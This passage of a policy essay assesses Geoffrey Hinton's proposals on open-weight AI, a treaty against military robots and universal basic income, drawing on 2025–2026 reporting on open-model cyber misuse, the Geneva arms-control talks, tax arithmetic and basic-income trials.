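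| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | 93 days |

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

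A few months can matter a lot to defenders. Suppose a new closed model can find a serious flaw present on a million computers. The software's maker gets access to the model immediately and takes two months to find and fix the flaw. After that, half the computers still vulnerable receive the fix each month. If open models catch up after seven months, the fix has had five months to spread, and about 31,000 computers are still vulnerable (1,000,000 ÷ 2⁵). If they catch up after four months, 250,000 are still vulnerable, eight times as many.

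This example is optimistic, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and then they don't need a model good enough to discover it on its own. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Hinton is right that it is too late to keep today's open models from criminals, but withholding the weights of the best closed models still gains some time. A ban on open weights in only one country would gain much less. On 3 December, Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only the United States banned open weights, attackers who lost access to Ergo could still use Kimi.

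### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

People have already used open-weight models in attacks. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen model to generate commands for infected computers. The team tentatively linked the malware to a Russian state hacking group. The malware reached Qwen through a service hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off its access. Hugging Face could not have done that if the hackers had run a copy of the model on their own machines.

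In August 2026, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reported that hacking groups tied to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. This doesn't show how much open weights contributed, because DeepSeek also hosts its models online. The same month, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

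Controlled tests suggest that more serious misuse is possible. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for any openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

This evidence supports the claim that attackers find open models useful. It is weaker support for Hinton's fear that poor criminals will gain abilities only rich organisations could afford, because the Russian and Chinese groups have government backing and could probably have got a capable model some other way.

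### Releasing models in stages

Some developers are trying to keep the benefits of open weights while giving defenders a head start. Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and give selected security partners early access in controlled environments. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after the release.

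Two weeks is better than nothing, but it's very short. In the example of the million computers, two more weeks of patching would reduce the number still exposed by about 30%. Large organisations often need longer than that just to test an update.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in more stages. A company would first offer a model through a service it can monitor, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only when tests and the state of outside defences justified it. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Relying on tests is more sensible than permanently banning all large open models, because size is a poor guide to danger and defences may improve. The tests have to measure what a model can do after fine-tuning, since its usual refusals are little evidence of that.

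### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

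The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This is probably because hacking has much in common with ordinary programming. A model that understands software well enough to repair it will often be able to attack it, even if its developer removes lessons in hacking. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash also scored 85.7%, so an attacker put off by Kimi's cuts could download that instead.

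Removing material may work better for biology, where dangerous tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and other organisations filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for small models. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. This is promising, but an attacker with enough data and computing power could train for longer.

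### What governments allow

The United States, the European Union and China do not ban open weights. In July 2026, the US administration considered restricting Chinese open models after the release of Kimi K3. Its options included sanctions on Chinese labs accused of training on the outputs of American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Mozilla's chief technology officer said that by September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

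The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is backwards if the aim is to prevent misuse, since a developer can still correct a closed model after a mistake.

The EU's AI Act lets developers publish weights and exempts open models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk.

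Chinese President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI at a 2026 conference in Shanghai, Scientific American reported. Any international limit on open weights would need China's agreement, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models.

Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because it would be in China's own interest. Hinton similarly told the senators that the United States and China both want to stop terrorists from making viruses, but will only pretend to cooperate on preventing cyberattacks because they carry them out against each other. An agreement to withhold models that fail a biological test is therefore more plausible than one covering hacking, even though most misuse so far has been hacking.

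## A ban on military robots, and a universal basic income

Hinton's other two proposals would require more of governments than of AI companies. He wants states to agree on a treaty against military robots and to pay everyone a basic income. In 2026 he acknowledged a serious difficulty with each.

### The case for a treaty

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision, so a drone that a soldier steers by video link doesn't count. Hinton opposed these weapons long before he left Google. In 2015 he signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In 2017 he and four other Canadian researchers asked Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to support an international ban. In October 2023, on CBS's *60 Minutes*, he called for a world treaty against military robots. Fortune (2023) reported that unemployment was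 his biggest worry at the time, and that military AI was a longer-term one.

Hinton's main argument is that the sight of their own citizens coming home in body bags stops rich countries from invading poor ones. He says in Briefly's *The godfather of AI says the tech is making war easier* that with autonomous weapons "you'll get dead robots coming back", and that arms makers will be pleased because robots are expensive to replace. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reports that he gave Grenada as an example of a small country that would be easier to invade.

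There is evidence for the first step of the argument. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time US casualties rose tenfold. But the argument applies equally to robots that soldiers operate from a safe distance. A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons would leave those robots legal, and an invader using them would still lose few soldiers. Hinton's phrase "military robots" covers both kinds, but diplomats are discussing only autonomous ones.

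Cheap robots can also help the weaker side. Hinton himself points out that a $500 drone can now destroy a tank, which makes invasion more expensive.

Hinton has never been optimistic about getting a treaty in time. He told the BBC in May 2024 that he wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for military AI, but didn't expect it until "after very nasty things have happened". Chemical weapons fit this pattern, since states banned their use in 1925, after gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. Blinding lasers are an exception, because states banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, while many think they need autonomous drones, so Hinton's forecast is probably right.

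### What Ukraine changed

Hinton had believed that people should try very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons, but in June 2026 he said the war in Ukraine had made the question "more complicated than I used to think". He told NBC News that "Ukraine is surviving because of drones" and that if modern warfare depends on them, "it's very hard to argue that one country should refuse to do it" (Business Insider's *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026)).

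Hinton was no longer confident that preventing these weapons should be a priority, and he no longer suggested that a country under attack should do without them while its enemy has them. He did not withdraw his argument that robots make invasion easier or reject a treaty that would bind both Russia and Ukraine, and he still called AI's role in war "a mess". NBC News' *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton says Anthropic strayed from its safety-first mission* describes his new view as "a reversal" of his scepticism about military AI. That description is fair for his view of military AI in general but too strong for his position on a treaty.

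Ukraine is also weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than Hinton's remarks suggest. As Business Insider notes, people still pilot and direct most of Ukraine's drones. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both armies use AI-powered drones. But a common use of AI is to steer a drone over the last stretch after an operator has picked the target, so jamming the radio link doesn't stop the drone. Because a person still decides whom to attack, Ukraine could keep that technology under a treaty that required a human decision.

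In 2024 a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. These are still isolated cases, but they may become more common. According to Kakissis, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could be taking the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

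### Defence, precision and verification

Opponents of a ban argue from self-defence. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes Ukraine as having to balance survival against ethics, and a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy has an obvious reason to let machines do more of the fighting. The history of landmines suggests that countries abandon weapons treaties when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared an invasion.

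A second argument is that machines might kill fewer civilians. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they don't panic or take revenge. This is possible, but a very accurate drone can still attack a farmer it has mistaken for a soldier. An army can also get the precision without autonomous weapons, by using AI to aim while a person chooses the target. The memorandum is less reassuring because, as Business Insider reports, the same administration gutted the Pentagon office responsible for reducing civilian harm.

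Verification is the hardest problem for a ban on military robots. Inspectors can count missiles and take samples at a chemical plant, but a software update can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous without changing its hardware. Inspectors would have to read the code to tell the difference, and no army will show its targeting software to its enemies.

Campaigners reply that a treaty doesn't have to cover every use of autonomy or catch every violation. Most of them want to ban weapons that target people, or that nobody can properly control, and to regulate the rest. This would allow systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current law is inadequate because it governs human decisions, and a machine that adapts to its surroundings may do something no human decided on. According to the 2015 letter, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so if the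 major powers mass-produce them, terrorists and dictators will soon have them too.

The narrower rule is much easier to defend than a ban on all military robots. It would still be hard to enforce during a war, but prosecutors could apply it afterwards, and it would probably discourage some companies from building the worst systems.

Companies acting alone can't easily keep their AI from being used for autonomous weapons. Anthropic asked that its Claude models not be used this way, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

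### Will rivals cooperate?

Hinton thinks states cooperate only where their interests align. He therefore expects the United States and China to work together to prevent an AI takeover, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to prevent nuclear war. He expects them only to pretend to cooperate on weapons, because they are rivals in that area.

The history of arms control partly supports him. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. But the superpowers also agreed limits on the nuclear missiles they aimed at each other, and largely kept to them. Each side could count the other's missiles, and both wanted to avoid an expensive race. So rivals can share an interest in limiting a weapon, and their ability to check on each other matters as much as their rivalry. This makes a ban on autonomous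 weapons harder to achieve, because compliance would be hard to verify. It may also weaken Hinton's hope that countries will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, because a secret training run is hard to detect from outside.

The theory was tested in Geneva on 25 August 2026, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" but didn't ask for a blanket ban, according to Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. At the time, neither organisation had confirmed any use of such weapons in battle.

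The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. During 15 hours of closed meetings, the United States and Russia worked to delete key clauses from a draft, including the requirement for human approval before an attack (קאהאן (2026), in *ברית מפתיעה*, citing the *Washington Post*).

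The conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

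Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that majority lost. On the last night, its members gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" they wanted became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still asked states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions. Russia objected to both, and by 3.30 the prohibitions had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for new rules, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. States will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding.

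This fits Hinton's theory in a slightly odd way. Russia and the United States are rivals, but their interests aligned because both wanted to avoid restrictions on these weapons. States at the conference split according to whether they expected to gain from the weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere, as happened with landmines and cluster bombs. In the UN General Assembly, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), so the treaty would have plenty of members. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

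### The advice to Downing Street

Hinton told the BBC in May 2024 that officials in the British prime minister's office had consulted him and that he had told them a universal basic income was a good idea. He expected AI to make the country richer but thought the money would go to the rich and not to the people who lost their jobs. The government said it had no plans to introduce a universal basic income.

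Elon Musk goes further and predicts a "universal high income" in a world where AI does all the work. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, contrasts this with Hinton's view that tech companies are thinking about short-term profits. According to Hinton, nobody will share the gains unless governments make them.

Hinton has since qualified his advice, saying that a basic income would stop people from starving but wouldn't give them back the dignity or purpose that many get from their jobs. There is good experimental evidence for this. Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to paid work, to about the same money without work, or to neither. Work improved their mental well-being, but money alone didn't. Two-thirds of the workers were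 willing to continue for a while without pay. Life in a refugee camp is very different from life in Britain, and people might mind being jobless less if nobody else had a job either, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that cash is enough.

### Who would pay?

His other qualification is that governments get much of their revenue by taxing wages, so if AI replaces workers, revenue falls just as more people need a basic income.

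Some rough British figures show how serious this could be. Suppose every adult gets £100 a week, close to the basic rate of universal credit, the main working-age benefit, for a single person over 25. The Office for National Statistics counts about 55 million adults, so the payment would cost £100 × 52 × 55 million, or £286 billion a year. In 2024–25, HM Revenue and Customs collected roughly £430 billion from national insurance and the income tax that employers deduct from pay. If average pay stays the same while employment falls, the sums look like this:

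| Fall in employment | Tax from wages | Cost of the payment | Cost as a share of that tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £430 billion | £286 billion | 67% |
| A quarter | £323 billion | £286 billion | 89% |
| A half | £215 billion | £286 billion | 133% |

The government already spends the tax in the first row on things like hospitals and schools, so it would need new money for a basic income even with full employment. It could find some of that money by cutting existing benefits. But £100 a week is less than half the full state pension, so the payment couldn't simply replace pensions.

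As a remedy, Hinton suggests taxing AI agents that replace workers, an idea he credits to Bill Gates. Gates proposed a similar tax on robots in 2017, reasoning that a factory worker pays income tax, so a robot that does the same work should bring in about as much tax.

A British employee on £40,000 generates about £5,490 in income tax and £7,440 in employee's and employer's national insurance, or £12,930 in total. If an AI agent does the job for £5,000 a year, the employer saves £40,250. If that all becomes profit, corporation tax at 25% brings in about £10,060, so the government loses only about a fifth of the revenue. It loses much more if the company books its profit abroad, or if competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers. The tax-base problem is real, but its size depends on who ends up with the money and whether the government can tax them.

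An agent tax would also be awkward to collect. One program might do a tenth of the work of 50 people, a company could merge a hundred agents into one, and a start-up that never had staff hasn't replaced anybody. The economist Lawrence Summers argued that Gates's version made little sense because it singled out robots, when plenty of other technology, such as word processors and mobile banking, also saves labour.

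The case for changing the balance of taxes is stronger. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxes labour at 25% or more, but software and equipment at only about 5%. This gives companies a reason to automate even when a machine is no better than a worker. Taxing profits and capital more heavily would reduce that bias without requiring anyone to count agents.

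### What the trials can test

Hinton cites a Welsh pilot as evidence that basic income helps people. From 2022, the Welsh government offered £1,600 a month before tax for two years to young people who were leaving care and turning 18. More than 600 joined, nearly everyone eligible. In interviews with the evaluators, recipients said they felt more financially secure. But the government didn't choose recipients at random, so the evaluators have to compare them with other care leavers, who may differ in ways that affect the results.

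The largest recent American trial had a stronger design. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund, randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced employment by about two percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year compared with the control group. They didn't move into better jobs, and improvements in stress and mental health faded after the first year.

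Finland's trial was more encouraging. In 2017 and 2018 it paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. Recipients worked about six more days than the control group in the second year and reported better well-being, though a change in the rules for other benefits may explain part of the extra work.

These trials are good evidence that most people don't stop working when they get a modest payment. But Hinton expects jobs to disappear whatever people choose, and no trial can reproduce that across a whole economy. The money in a trial also comes from outside, so nobody's taxes go up, and there are too few recipients to affect rents or wages. Recipients also know the payments will end, which gives them a reason to stay employable.

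### Objections and alternatives

Many economists object that paying everyone wastes money on people who don't need it. The OECD calculated in 2017 that a basic income costing no more than existing working-age benefits would be far below the poverty line in most rich countries. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, prefers a negative income tax, which pays the most to people with no earnings and less as they earn more. This would cost much less than a basic income at today's employment levels, but the saving would be far smaller if half of all adults had no work, because so many would qualify for the full amount. The case for universal payments therefore gets stronger as Hinton's forecast comes closer to being true.

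This is a reason to prepare a system now and expand it only if necessary. The economist Anton Korinek has suggested starting with a very small basic income that would rise as workers' share of national income fell. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, and Jones and Marinescu found that it hadn't reduced overall employment. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could pay a dividend in the same way, and its income wouldn't depend on wages. The main attraction of the rival idea, that governments should guarantee jobs, is that work would give people a sense of purpose, which none of these schemes would do.

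### Have the jobs started to go?

Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

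Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and not only about the timing. They also talk to patients and advise other doctors, so a program that reads scans well can do only part of their job. And when scans became quicker to read, doctors ordered more of them.

Hinton now says AI may not put doctors out of work, because demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people would use much more of it if it were cheaper. He worries more about jobs like his niece's. She answers complaints to a health service, and a chatbot has cut the time for each letter from 25 minutes to five. Unless people write five times as many complaints, the service will need fewer people to answer them.

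In December 2025, Hinton told CNN that AI would become able to replace many more jobs in 2026. So far there is no mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, though employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total US layoffs in a typical month.

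AI's effect on jobs may show up in hiring rather than layoffs, though. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people whom companies never hired. AI is one possible cause, but higher interest rates and a hiring boom just after the pandemic could also explain some of it.

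The early stages of Hinton's forecast might look like this, but so might an ordinary slump in office work. In either case, a basic income would be an expensive response at present. Unemployment insurance and help for first-time job seekers would reach those affected at a much lower cost.
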